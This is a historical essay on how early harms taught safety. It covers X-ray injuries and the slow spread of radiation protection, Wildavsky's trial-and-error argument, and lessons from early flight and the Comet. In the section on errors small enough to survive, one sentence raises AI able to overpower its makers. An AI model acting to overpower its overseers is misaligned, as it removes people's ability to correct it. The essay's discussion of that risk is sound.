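# Learning from early harms in the development of transformative technologies

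## What does it mean to learn from early harms?

New technologies often cause *early harms*, which are injuries or deaths that happen before reliable protection against them exists. The burns of the first X-ray workers are a well-known example. Such harms have often led to safety rules, because somebody worked out what had gone wrong and later workers did things differently. *Learning through casualties* means finding out from people who got hurt what is dangerous and how to prevent it. It is an old way of making technology safe, but people have to be injured or killed first, and people now disagree about whether it can work for artificial intelligence.

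The disagreement is mostly about AI far more consequential than a new consumer product. The usual term is *transformative AI*. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That left a lot of room for judgment, so he added a more detailed version, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

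- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- It could drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

The term "transformative AI" describes effects on society, regardless of what the machine's mind is like. Artificial general intelligence means a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field. Karnofsky wanted a looser term that would also include systems with only a few very strong abilities, such as generating and testing scientific hypotheses.

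In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that most people who encounter the definition imagine something too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Economists have made the same comparison. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which opens a volume of papers from a September 2025 Stanford conference, says transformative AI may be the most consequential economic change since the Industrial Revolution. The definition doesn't imply that the change will be harmful, but a technology on that scale affects nearly everyone, so mistakes made with it could also have effects that widespread.

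### From an injury to a safety rule

For a harm to make a technology safer, someone has to notice it, find its cause, devise a remedy and get the people who run the technology to adopt it. Someone also has to preserve the lesson after everyone who remembers the harm has left. Learning is effective only if every step is complete, according to ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists.

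*Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) divides the process inside an organisation into 11 steps in four stages: investigating, planning a response, carrying it out and evaluating it. Because each stage depends on the one before, the paper estimates the share of possible learning that an organisation achieves by multiplying together the proportions of the stages it performs correctly. The same method can be applied to the five steps that follow an injury, where much of the learning can be lost even if no single step looks especially bad. An organisation that gets each step right 90% of the time will learn from about 59% of its injuries. At 80%, it will learn from about 33%.

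To find out where organisations lose learning potential, they emailed the 2,200 members of the Dutch Society for Safety Science, recruited others through personal contacts, and analysed 303 complete responses from seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. Organisations lost learning potential especially at the evaluation stage, when they should check whether they took the planned action and whether it worked. The results are based on safety officers' opinions of their own employers, and most of the people contacted never replied, so the survey is better evidence of where learning is lost than of how much is lost.

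Each step can fail in its own way. Harms are hardest to notice when they have a long *latency*, the time between exposure to a danger and the appearance of the harm. The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) point out in *Averting Catastrophe* that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. People continued to be exposed during that time. There were also too many chemicals to monitor, with American firms then using more than sixty thousand commercially. Even when a worker sees a harm at once, fear of blame may keep it out of the records.

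Finding the cause, or *attribution*, means establishing that a particular technology, and a particular feature of it, did the damage. Cancer shows why this is difficult. Morone and Woodhouse cite careful estimates that chemicals at work and in consumer products, together with air and water pollution, accounted for 4 to 10% of American cancer deaths, well behind tobacco and diet. A doctor usually cannot tell which cause produced a particular patient's cancer. Mesothelioma is an exception because it is rare and has one dominant cause, asbestos, so a cluster of cases is strong evidence of asbestos exposure. In industrial accidents, investigators often stop too early, when they have found the operator who made the mistake but have not asked why one mistake could do so much damage.

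Organisational theorists distinguish *single-loop learning*, in which a firm corrects a particular fault, from *double-loop learning*, in which it also questions the assumptions and policies that produced the fault. If a valve breaks, single-loop learning means replacing it, while double-loop learning also means asking why the whole plant relied on one valve. Double-loop learning is more likely to prevent an accident that looks different from the last one.

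A lesson can be learned and written down and still not be applied. The sociologist Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, takes an example from a book by Lee Clarke. In 1981 an electrical fault started a fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, and toxic soot spread through the building and into the streets. The state fire code required builders to seal ventilation shafts near mechanical rooms, which would have kept the chemicals in one room, but New York State had exempted itself from the code. Companies have a further reason to hold back, because a firm that documents a danger thoroughly may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

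People then forget what they have learned. ESReDA quotes the chemical-safety writer Trevor Kletz: "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." ESReDA takes a more hopeful view in its guidelines, because a firm can build what it has learned into equipment, design rules and operating procedures. This seems right, and it suggests that physical changes last longer than warnings in a training course, which protect people only as long as someone gives the course. A sealed ventilation shaft, for example, protects people who have never heard of the fire in Binghamton.

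People can also learn from a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Drupsteen and colleagues note that similar failures precede accidents and near misses, and that which one occurs depends only on whether defences are present. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so they offer more to learn from. But they are easy to ignore, whereas a catastrophe draws attention from managers and regulators, as well as money, at least for a while.

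### Who gets hurt

The political scientist Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error*, "Pioneers pay the costs of premature development." That is often true, but "pioneers" can refer to people in very different positions.

Inventors usually know more about the danger than anyone else, even if they know little. They choose to take the risk and stand to gain from it. They can also act on what they learn. For example, an experimenter who burns a hand can change the apparatus the next day. Employees are in a weaker position. They may spend far longer near the hazard than the inventor did, they depend on their employer for information about it, and they do not agree to every danger in a job just by taking it. According to Short, people distrust official assurances about risk partly because their choice of jobs is limited and those responsible are not candid. Extra pay for dangerous work does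 little to justify the risk if the worker does not know how dangerous the work is.

Patients and other users get a direct benefit, which may be large. A seriously ill patient can reasonably accept a treatment that would be reckless for a healthy person. But patients and users rely on someone else's account of the risk, and that person often wants the treatment or product to succeed.

Bystanders harmed by a technology cannot sensibly be called its pioneers, because they never agreed to take the risk. The residents of Bhopal, India, were bystanders when a chemical leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant there in 1984. The leak killed several thousand people and injured nearly two hundred thousand, by Morone and Woodhouse's count.

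Making one group safer can also make another less safe. Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, argued that car safety should cover pedestrians as well as the people inside the car. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, applies the criticism to AI. It argues that developers concentrate on making the technical component robust, which is like building a car that survives a crash better than its passengers do. It also argues that AI safety should focus on harms that marginalised communities already face. Even readers who reject that priority can accept the narrower point that nobody can judge whether a system is safe without considering where people use it and who is nearby.

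These differences affect how quickly anyone learns, as well as how fair the process is. Injured inventors can fix the cause themselves, while injured bystanders need a journalist, a court or a regulator to inform someone who can. Courts have done this badly where the harm is slow to appear. Short concludes that American injury law has not effectively deterred companies from causing latent injuries, nor reliably compensated the people who suffered them.

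### Trial and error, and "trial without error"

Aaron Wildavsky, who taught at Berkeley, made one of the best-known arguments that a society should let people take such risks. He developed it most fully in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, but he had set out the core of it in a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania.

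*Trial and error* means trying something, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Wildavsky used *trial without error* to describe the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He thought the rule was impossible to satisfy because nobody can know in advance how a new thing will turn out. He quoted the social scientist Herbert Simon, who granted that learning from experience is costly but thought that using research to anticipate experience is costly too, and often much less reliable.

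Wildavsky's more surprising claim was that the rule would kill people. A ban leaves existing dangers in place, including those that the new technology would have reduced. It may also push people towards more dangerous alternatives. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a favourable review of the book for Reason, Walter Olson writes that utilities burn more coal if regulators block nuclear power, and that more people drive if needless precautions make flying expensive. Fewer trials also mean fewer mistakes to learn from. First models are rarely reliable, and Wildavsky observed that a second generation can't improve on the first if the first is never built.

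Wildavsky also argued that because richer societies are healthier, a rule that makes a society poorer causes deaths, though nobody can name the victims. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, repeats Peter Huber's estimate that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

All this rests on a contrast between *anticipation*, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, and *resilience*, which means building up enough wealth, knowledge and organisation to recover from harms that nobody predicted. Anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to stop it without making things worse. By Short's account, Wildavsky favoured anticipation where people can predict the danger and also know what to do about it, and resilience everywhere else.

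The examples about coal and driving are persuasive, but they prove less than Wildavsky wanted. They show that regulators should compare the risk of a new technology with that of whatever people will use instead. Regulators can do this in advance, which is anticipation done properly. The argument from wealth is weaker. Wildavsky reasoned that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the new things must on balance increase safety. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that some of the credit for better health belongs to public monitoring, which governments set up in anticipation of trouble. He also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who received which. Wildavsky admitted this omission, which is a serious one for the family of a bystander who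 is killed.

### Errors small enough to survive

Trial and error works only while the damage from a failure stays within the part of the system that took the risk. Under what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, the stability of the whole depends on risk-taking by its parts. For example, a company can fail while the market carries on, and a test pilot's death can make the next aircraft better. In a passage that Short quotes, Wildavsky wrote that "one must sample the unknown in small doses", and he applied this to nuclear power in his letter about Three Mile Island. He opposed a ban, but he would have wanted to limit nuclear power had it looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because a society that relies on one source cannot fall back on another. He also accepted that depending on resilience alone would overwhelm a society's capacity to respond.

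Spreading risks across many parts helps only if the parts fail separately. In a tightly connected system, one failure can bring down the backups as well, so trials that seemed small and separate can put the whole system at risk.

Morone and Woodhouse agreed that trial and error is a necessary part of most complex decisions, but they described conditions in which it fails. Some trials expose very large areas, even the whole planet. Some errors are partly or wholly irreversible, such as the extinction of a species or the contamination of groundwater that takes centuries to recover. Long latency causes trouble even when each dose is tiny, because if millions of people take that dose every day for twenty-five years, the total exposure is large by the time anyone falls ill.

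Learning from an early harm requires that enough people and working institutions remain to notice the harm, find its cause, and change what they do next. The person who made the mistake does not have to survive. Many pioneers did not, and others learned from their deaths. Some researchers claim that AI able to overpower its makers would allow no second attempt. If they are right, Wildavsky's case for trial and error does not extend to such a system, even if he was right about everything else.

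## How were the first X-ray workers hurt, and what stopped it?

The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895 at the University of Würzburg, while sending electricity through a glass tube that held almost no air. The rays went through flesh and darkened photographic plates. On New Year's Day 1896 he mailed copies of his paper to colleagues, some with a photograph of the bones in a hand. A Viennese newspaperman got hold of a set, and within a week people across Europe and the United States were reading about the discovery.

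The equipment needed to repeat the experiment was already available. Serwer notes in *The Rise of Radiation Protection* (1976) that glassblowers had been making such tubes for physicists since the 1850s and that electrical firms sold the coils that powered them. A basic set cost about £30, so almost anyone who was curious could start at once.

### The first injuries

Serwer thinks the first report of harm from X-rays was probably the one Professor Daniel of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee signed on 23 March 1896, 82 days after Röntgen posted his paper. In February Daniel had wanted to use X-rays to locate a bullet in a child's head, and he tried the method first on a colleague, Dr Dudley. According to *Early victims of X-rays* (Sansare, Khanna and Karjodkar, 2011), he ran a tube half an inch from Dudley's hair for an hour. Three weeks later the hair fell out, leaving a bald patch about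 two inches wide.

More cases followed that summer. A professor in Minnesota who knew about Dudley's hair loss warned William Levy against X-raying his head. Levy wanted surgeons to remove a bullet that had been in his head for ten years, so he sat through fourteen hours of exposures in one day anyway. The picture showed the bullet, but his scalp blistered, his lips cracked and bled, and one ear swelled to twice its size. Near New York, H. D. Hawks had to stop demonstrating a powerful machine after four days, and the skin later came off his hand. When the *Electrical Review* asked readers for similar experiences, a Boston tube maker replied that a worker who regularly tested tubes had a burning left hand and blamed chemicals.

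The physicist Elihu Thomson tested the effects of X-rays by deliberately exposing the little finger of his left hand over several days. He damaged it badly and then warned others against overexposure. In *Radiation*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report on early warnings, Lambert calls this one of the more absurd acts of the period. That seems harsh, since Thomson risked one finger to learn what others were learning through injuries to their hands and faces.

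Published reports of injuries then became rarer. According to Sansare and colleagues, the Boston doctor E. A. Codman reviewed the literature in 1902 and found 88 cases, of which 55 dated from 1896 and only one from 1901. Sansare and colleagues suspect that injuries had stopped being news. Serwer credits better photographic plates, screens that intensified the image, and tubes with a controllable vacuum. Operators bought these to get sharper pictures in less time, and the shorter exposures also burned fewer people. Both explanations are probably right, but Codman could count only harm that had already appeared.

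### Why operators put their own hands in the beam

The vacuum in early X-ray tubes changed as they warmed up and as they aged, and the rays changed with it. Operators called a tube "hard" if its rays penetrated well and "soft" if they did not, and they had to know which they had before they could take a useful picture. The quickest test was to hold a hand between the tube and a fluorescent screen and look at the bones. Right-handed people typically used the left hand, so that hand was often the worse injured, as the radiology historian Adrian Thomas notes in AuntMinnieEurope's *Was Clarence Dally a radiology martyr or victim?* (2019).

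A single test did no obvious damage. Burns took hours, days or weeks to appear, so operators felt nothing at the time to make them pull the hand away. Doctors had also begun treating skin disease with the rays, and Serwer explains that they usually continued until the patient's skin turned slightly red, which they took as a sign that the treatment was working and that they should stop. Many practitioners therefore saw red, scaly hands as a minor ailment, worth accepting in return for a marvellous tool.

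They also disagreed about what caused the burns. By 1897 most people in the field accepted that working close to the tube could hurt them, but through 1900 most medical practitioners blamed static electricity around the glass. Their evidence was that sparks sometimes jumped between tube and patient, moving the tube further away prevented burns, and a grounded sheet of aluminium seemed to help. On this theory lead was a poor shield, because an ungrounded piece might concentrate the charge near the skin. Many of those who took any precautions therefore used thin aluminium or tin, which let most of the rays through.

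By 1898 experimenters had compared ungrounded lead with grounded aluminium or tin on their own fingers. The results clearly counted against the electrical theory, but few doctors changed their minds. They thought a laboratory test on one or two fingers was weak evidence compared with thousands of patients, and defenders of the theory insisted that anyone who blamed X-rays must first rule out every other cause.

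Robert Kienböck, a young Viennese physician, found stronger evidence by accident. His hard tube broke while he was treating six patients, and all six quickly developed skin reactions after he switched to a soft one. The soft tube had a weaker static charge but gave off more intense X-rays. Kienböck then exposed one side of an animal to each kind of tube, and the side facing the soft tube reacted first. Lead protected the skin, but rubber, which blocks electricity, did not. The shadows the lead left on the skin pointed back to the point where the X-rays originated. He published in 1900, and his opponents conceded only gradually over the next several years.

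People knew within months that X-ray machines were dangerous, but they took more than four years to agree on which feature of the machines caused the injuries. Until then, many of them used the wrong shield.

### How a burn became a cancer

Nobody in 1896 knew that X-rays can damage the DNA in skin cells. A large dose kills enough cells to cause a burn, while cells that survive with damaged DNA may keep dividing and turn cancerous many years later.

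The best figures on how long the harm took to appear come from *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015, *Insights into Imaging*), which collected dates for nearly 200 X-ray users who died of skin cancer. On average, chronic inflammation of the skin appeared 8.5 years after a person started work, cancer or the loss of a first finger came after 19.5 years, and death came after 30.4. These times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 12 years for the time to death.

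Some of these workers received a huge dose within weeks and soon became ill. Others built up damage so slowly that they thought they were immune to X-rays. By the time their skin broke down, they had often been working more safely for years, and stopping altogether did little good.

Latency also led early researchers to underestimate how long cancer took to appear. In a German assessment from 1911, Hesse put the average time from first exposure to cancer at nine years, less than half the later figure. X-rays had been in use for only fifteen years, so he could count only the people who had fallen ill fastest.

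### Clarence Dally and Elizabeth Fleischman

Clarence Dally was a glassblower in Thomas Edison's laboratory in New Jersey. Edison hoped to make a lamp that glowed under X-rays, and Dally made and tested the tubes. In the New York World's *Edison Fears Hidden Perils of the X-Rays* (1903), Dally's doctor said that Dally put his hand between the tube and the viewing screen "continuously, day after day". At exhibitions, Dally also put his head in front of the tube so that visitors could look through his head, and his hair and moustache fell out.

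Smithsonian magazine's *Clarence Dally* recounts that when Dally's left hand became swollen and painful, he switched to the right. He slept with both hands in water to ease the burning. Skin grafts failed and cancer developed. Surgeons removed his left arm in 1901 or 1902 (accounts differ), then four fingers of his right hand, then the right arm. He died in October 1904, aged 39.

Edison told the New York World that he had warned Dally after having trouble with his own eyesight, and that Dally insisted on using the most powerful tube he could find. This may be true, but it is an employer's account of an injured employee. Edison was free to use a weak tube and then give up X-rays entirely, while testing tubes was Dally's job. Edison did keep him on the payroll when he could no longer work. He also abandoned the lamp, which he had concluded "would kill everybody who would use it continuously",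 so Dally's injuries may have protected many customers.

Kemerink and colleagues record an X-ray victim named Clausen who died in 1900, before Dally, although Sansare and colleagues repeat the common belief that Dally was the first person to die from X-rays. Dally's case mattered more because of what doctors learned from it while he was alive. In late 1902, they found out that the skin trouble many of them shared had become cancer in Dally, one of Edison's assistants. Serwer treats this as a turning point, because doctors who had hoped X-rays would cure cancer now had to consider that the rays might be giving them cancer.

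Elizabeth Fleischman, a radiographer in San Francisco, had several cancer patients in her care by 1900, according to FoundSF's *X-ray Photographer*, a local history page. She lost an arm to radiation injury and died in August 1905. Abramovich writes that she kept running her laboratory and practice throughout her illness, and that her tombstone reads "I think I did some good in this world."

Little else about her is certain. The engineer John Lienhard observes that much of what we know about her comes from one 1900 newspaper article and an obituary. *Elizabeth Fleischman-Aschheim* (Surabhi and Ganti, 2025) gives her birth year as 1867, which would make her 38 when she died, but Sansare and colleagues give 1859.

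### How large was the risk?

Stories like these cannot show how dangerous the work was, because they leave out the people who were not harmed. To estimate the risk, Kemerink and colleagues needed to know how many people had used X-rays, but nobody had kept count.

One study started from the *Ehrenbuch*, a German book of honour with biographies of 404 people who died from radiation work, and added eight Dutch victims missing from it. About two-thirds of those with a known profession were doctors. The rest included technicians, engineers, nuns and one priest. Skin cancer caused 71% of the deaths with a known cause, and blood disease caused 20%. A few people died by electrocution.

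To estimate the total number of users they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals, called mark-recapture. The people in the book who were working in a given year play the part of marked animals, and the membership list of an X-ray society is the sample. If marked people are as common on the list as in the whole profession, then

total users = (people in the book ÷ people in the book who are also on the list) × everyone on the list.

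In the paper's illustration, 54 people are marked, the list has 62 names and 12 people are in both, so the total is (54 ÷ 12) × 62 = 279. The real estimates come from a variant that corrects for small samples and gives slightly lower totals. They put the number of medical X-ray users in the United States at about 270 in 1900 and 610 in 1903, and in Germany at about 800 in 1905 and 1,170 in 1908.

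A beginner's risk of eventually dying from the work is the number of future victims who started in a given year divided by everyone who started that year. It was about 1.3% in Germany in 1905–1908 (2.8 out of about 220) and about 2.1% in the United States in 1900–1903 (2.5 out of 118). For 1896, the estimates are 13% in Germany and 24% in the United States. Across all countries, the risk fell from over 10% just after the discovery of X-rays to nearly zero for people who started in 1935.

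The figures for 1900 to 1908 are rough, and the earlier ones are much rougher. Sampling error alone gives the German total of 1,170 a standard deviation of 275. The method also assumes that future victims joined societies as often as everyone else, which was not quite true. Kemerink and colleagues had no usable lists from the 1890s, so they assumed that about the same number of people took up X-rays each year and estimated the risk from the number of victims. They call the 1896 results somewhat speculative. If unusually many people took up X-rays during that year's craze, the true risk was lower than estimated.

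Other errors instead make the work look safer than it was. A victim missing from the book lowers the death count but hardly affects the estimated size of the profession. People who started in the 1930s would typically have died in the 1960s, when fewer people may have been adding names. The method also misses occasional users and the beauty-parlour staff who removed hair with X-rays.

Even so, a fall from more than 10% to about 2% is too large to dismiss. Someone who started in 1896 and someone who started in 1901 worked under the same conditions from 1901 onwards. If the first person faced several times the risk, much of the difference must come from those first five years, when exposures were longest, though the kind of person who took up X-rays first may also have contributed. Either way, much of the improvement began before anyone had issued formal rules.

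Risk varied by job as well as by date. In Germany, people who made and sold the equipment were 2.8 times as likely as doctors to become victims. The study doesn't establish why, but workers like Dally had to test X-ray tubes as part of their job.

Kemerink and colleagues also estimated that victims lost 9.5 years of life on average, which they describe as not excessive. That figure does not reflect the great suffering involved. The physicist Friedrich Dessauer, who started experimenting at 15, lived to 81 but had more than a hundred operations.

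### Shielding, dose and the rules of 1903

The Boston dentist William Rollins worked out much of what operators needed to do to work safely, but many of his colleagues ignored him. By Lambert's account, he published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging the smallest possible exposure for patients as well as operators. He proposed enclosing the tube in shielding and narrowing the beam. He also devised a simple test for the shielding, which was good enough if a photographic plate placed outside it did not fog within seven minutes.

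They paid more attention to the courts. From 1900 patients began to win damages for burns, and in 1902 a German physician who had already received a criminal conviction for negligent injury faced a claim for 36,000 marks. He was a fierce defender of the electrical theory and had left the clothed parts of his patient unshielded. Shortly afterwards Heinrich Albers-Schönberg, who edited the leading German radiology journal, published a set of precautions. He advised:

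- keeping exposures under four minutes, at a distance of 30 centimetres, no more than three times a day
- putting lead around the tube, and between the tube and the operator
- no longer testing tubes with one's own hand.

Albers-Schönberg wrote openly that he wanted to protect physicians from lawsuits as well as patients from burns. Serwer describes the numbers as common sense informed by experience, since nobody had studied how harm varied with dose. Some colleagues thought them too strict. Albers-Schönberg already had chronic skin inflammation, and he died of his X-ray injuries in 1921.

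Doctors also began to measure exposure. While they believed that patients differed greatly in sensitivity, they had little reason to measure the rays and watched the skin instead. Kienböck argued that the same dose of X-rays produces the same reaction in the same tissue of people of the same age. From 1902 inventors sold devices that estimated the dose from chemical changes. The devices were crude, but they let operators stop at a chosen dose instead of waiting for a burn.

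In 1913 the American inventor William Coolidge introduced a more controllable tube that greatly reduced doses to patients and staff. The same year, the German Röntgen society issued the first formal protection guidelines from a professional body, and its British counterpart followed in 1915. The First World War then led large numbers of poorly trained people to operate X-ray machines, and they often watched a live image because developing film took time and money. Kemerink and colleagues found a small rise in the number of future victims among workers who started around then.

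Written guidelines did not reach everyone. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator* (Eller, 1920), an American dentist describes buying the best machine he could find and asking about protection. The sellers told him repeatedly that the glass bowl around the tube was enough and that he needed no lead screen. About a year later the skin of his right hand broke out, and a doctor told him to paint it with iodine.

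### From Ironside Bruce to the 1928 recommendations

Ironside Bruce was a well-known London radiologist and the author of a standard atlas. He died in 1921, aged 42, of aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Researchers had linked radiation to fatal anaemia shortly before the First World War, but only around 1920 did most of the profession accept the link, which meant that a radiologist could be in danger even if his hands were healthy.

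Newspapers asked whether hospitals were shielding their tubes properly. The Röntgen Society responded with an editorial that mocked the press's scientific competence. But Adrian Thomas, honorary librarian of the British Institute of Radiology, credits the outcry with the creation of the British X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, which set protection standards for both X-rays and radium. Its secretaries, Stanley Melville and George Harrison Orton, were colleagues of Bruce and also suffered from diseases caused by radiation.

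National committees still needed a common unit and some idea of a limit. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a "tolerance dose", an amount a worker could supposedly absorb without harm. He set it at one hundredth of the dose that reddens skin, spread over a month. Lambert converts this to about 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times today's limit for workers. In 1928 the second International Congress of Radiology adopted the röntgen as the unit of exposure, created a permanent protection committee and agreed the first international recommendations. By 1935 that committee had explicitly based its advice on the tolerance dose.

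The following year radiologists dedicated a monument in Hamburg to the X-ray and radium workers who had died. It had 169 names on it, as did the first edition of the accompanying book of honour. Kemerink and colleagues note that the 1959 edition had 360. Many of the added people had probably received their fatal doses decades earlier, so the longer list did not mean that the work was becoming more dangerous.

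The main technical remedies were already emerging when Dally died in 1904, so his death does not explain them. Rollins had described shielding, inventors were selling dose meters and Albers-Schönberg had published his precautions, though news of Dally's cancer had helped to prompt those precautions. Bruce's death came after the Coolidge tube and the German and British guidelines. After 1921 the profession added committees, an agreed unit and international standards, so his death mainly helped to organise existing knowledge.

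### Why it took decades

Britain had no law specifically on radiation safety until 1961, 65 years after Dudley's hair fell out. Until then the profession relied on voluntary recommendations. In the 1940s and 1950s many shoe shops had X-ray machines that let children watch their toes move. Lambert reports doses of up to one röntgen a minute and considers the exposure of the children and staff totally unnecessary.

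The delay was partly due to ignorance. Cancers developed slowly, and the dispute over static electricity also made the danger hard to see. Without a shared unit, nobody could write a precise limit. Richard Doll (1995) writes in *Hazards of ionising radiation* that scientists did not begin to measure the risks in people until about half a century after the discovery, because epidemiology in 1895 dealt almost entirely with infectious disease. Early limits therefore aimed to prevent burns, which people could see. In 1949, experts meeting in Canada finally concluded that any dose might carry some risk and that exposure should be as low as practicable.

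But many practitioners had seen enough to act much earlier. Serwer found that injured doctors often did not protect themselves quickly, even though they controlled their own equipment and felt the results. They organised surveys of injuries after bad press in 1897 and 1898, wrote precautions after the lawsuits, and formed a committee after the outcry over Bruce. When nobody outside was threatening the profession, it moved slowly, although its own members were suffering much of the harm. Radium users, including Marie Curie, also had injured fingers before 1903, but there were no lawsuits or headlines, and protection lagged behind that for X-rays until after the war.

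Loyalty to the new field also kept some X-ray workers quiet about their injuries. *Radiation Evangelists*, a history of early radiation therapy, describes practitioners who kept their faith in the technology despite clear evidence that it was hurting them. One of them, Heber Robarts, the first president of the American Roentgen Ray Society, began working with radium partly in the hope of treating the cancer that X-rays had given him. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the Philadelphia radiologist Mihran Kassabian played down his injuries for eight years because he feared they would discredit radiology, and he entered hospital for his first operation under a false name. His colleagues could have learned from his case much sooner if he had told them.

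## Did flight and nuclear research learn in the same way?

X-ray workers often waited years to learn how badly they were injured. In flying and in early experiments with plutonium, the harm usually came within seconds, and nobody doubted the cause. If delay and doubt were the main obstacles to safety, people in these two fields should have learned much faster. They sometimes did, but in both fields more people died after a first death had given clear warning.

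### What the Wright brothers took from Lilienthal

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 flights in gliders he built. He hung from the frame and steered by swinging his body. On 9 August 1896 his glider stalled, meaning the wing met the air at too steep an angle to hold the glider up. The nose dropped, and he could not shift his weight far enough to recover. He fell about 15 metres and died the next day.

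Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio with his brother Orville, later said that his active interest in flight began with Lilienthal's death. The brothers concluded that a pilot needed better control than shifting his body weight could give, so they built gliders with wings that the pilot could twist. They put the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose, in front of the wings. Orville later explained that they kept it there because it prevented the kind of dive that had killed Lilienthal. They also calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. They thought this was far too little practice, and got their own by gliding low over sand.

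Lilienthal had also published measurements, which the brothers used to design their wings. The calculation was

lift = *k* × wing area × (airspeed)² × lift coefficient.

The lift coefficient, which came from Lilienthal's table, depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The number *k*, called Smeaton's coefficient, describes how hard moving air pushes on a flat surface. Engineers had long used a value of 0.005, with force in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour.

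According to NASA, the brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted. They had designed it to carry its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-an-hour wind, but it could barely lift itself. From their flights they worked out that *k* was closer to 0.0033 (the modern value is 0.00326). That correction explains only about half of the shortfall, so they also had reason to suspect the table. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to an engineer who advised the brothers, Wright (1901) noted that Lilienthal had made separate tables for natural wind and still air, and that the values for natural wind were about 50% higher.

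To check Lilienthal's table, the Wright brothers mounted a model wing and a flat plate on a wheel attached to a bicycle's handlebars and rode through Dayton. According to NASA's *1901 bicycle tests*, the wing gave much less lift than the table predicted, but the brothers could not control the conditions well enough to trust the result. They then built a wind tunnel and tested 38 model wings, each at 45 angles. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission recounts that by December 1901 they had found, to their surprise, that Lilienthal's table was largely correct. The main error was in Smeaton's coefficient. The table also applied to a particular wing shape, which was different from theirs.

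The Wright brothers learned about control from Lilienthal's death, but it could not have shown them that *k*, the coefficient they used to calculate lift, was wrong. They found that out by measuring, without anyone getting hurt.

### From the first passenger death to routine investigation

On 17 September 1908 Orville Wright was demonstrating an aeroplane to the US Army at Fort Myer, Virginia, with Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge as his passenger. A propeller blade split, and the damaged propeller tore loose a wire that braced the tail. The aeroplane dived into the ground. Selfridge died that evening, the first person to die in the crash of a powered aeroplane, and Orville broke a thigh and several ribs. An Army board examined the accident, the brothers changed the propellers and the bracing, and Orville completed the Army's trials the following summer. The brothers learned from the crash very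 quickly, and it helped that Orville, who understood the machine best, had survived.

As flying spread, the people who built an aircraft were less often on board when it crashed, and somebody else had to find the cause. Britain's Royal Aero Club published a report on a fatal crash in 1912. The British military appointed an inspector of accidents in 1915, and his branch moved to the Air Ministry after the First World War. In the United States, a 1926 law required the Department of Commerce to investigate civil crashes. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted common rules for inquiries in 1951. Under the current rules, investigations are meant to prevent accidents and should not assign blame.

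Blame can end an inquiry too soon, as happened with the de Havilland Comet. In May 1952 this British aircraft became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. That October a Comet failed to take off at Rome and ran off the runway. Investigators blamed the pilot, Harry Foote, and his airline moved him to slow freighters. Peter Duffey, a first officer who had flown on that aircraft's journey out from Britain, was still indignant about the finding nearly 70 years later, when he was interviewed for Flight Safety Australia's *Night of the Comet*. In March 1953 another Comet failed to take off at Karachi in much the same way, and all 11 people on board died. De Havilland then reshaped the front edge of the wing so that the aircraft would tolerate the same mistake.

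### How investigators found what broke the Comet

The Comet flew above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The skin stretched on every climb and relaxed on every descent. Metal that is loaded repeatedly can crack even if no single load comes close to breaking it, which engineers call *fatigue*.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner, call sign Yoke Peter, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights the next day. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, looked for possible causes, considered fire the most likely and ordered a long list of modifications. The Board's chairman told the minister that these covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested".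 Another advisory body admitted that nobody had found the cause, but saw no reason to restrict the aircraft. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, Yoke Yoke, crashed near Naples after about the same time in the air, killing 21 people.

The committee had thought about fatigue, but mainly in the wings. Its members trusted the cabin because De Havilland had tested sections of it to twice the working pressure. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains that engineers then believed a cabin that survived this pressure undamaged would never fail from fatigue. When doubts arose in 1953, the company repeatedly applied normal working pressure to the front section. It lasted 18,000 cycles before cracking at a window corner, more than the roughly 10,000 flights the company expected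 an aircraft to make.

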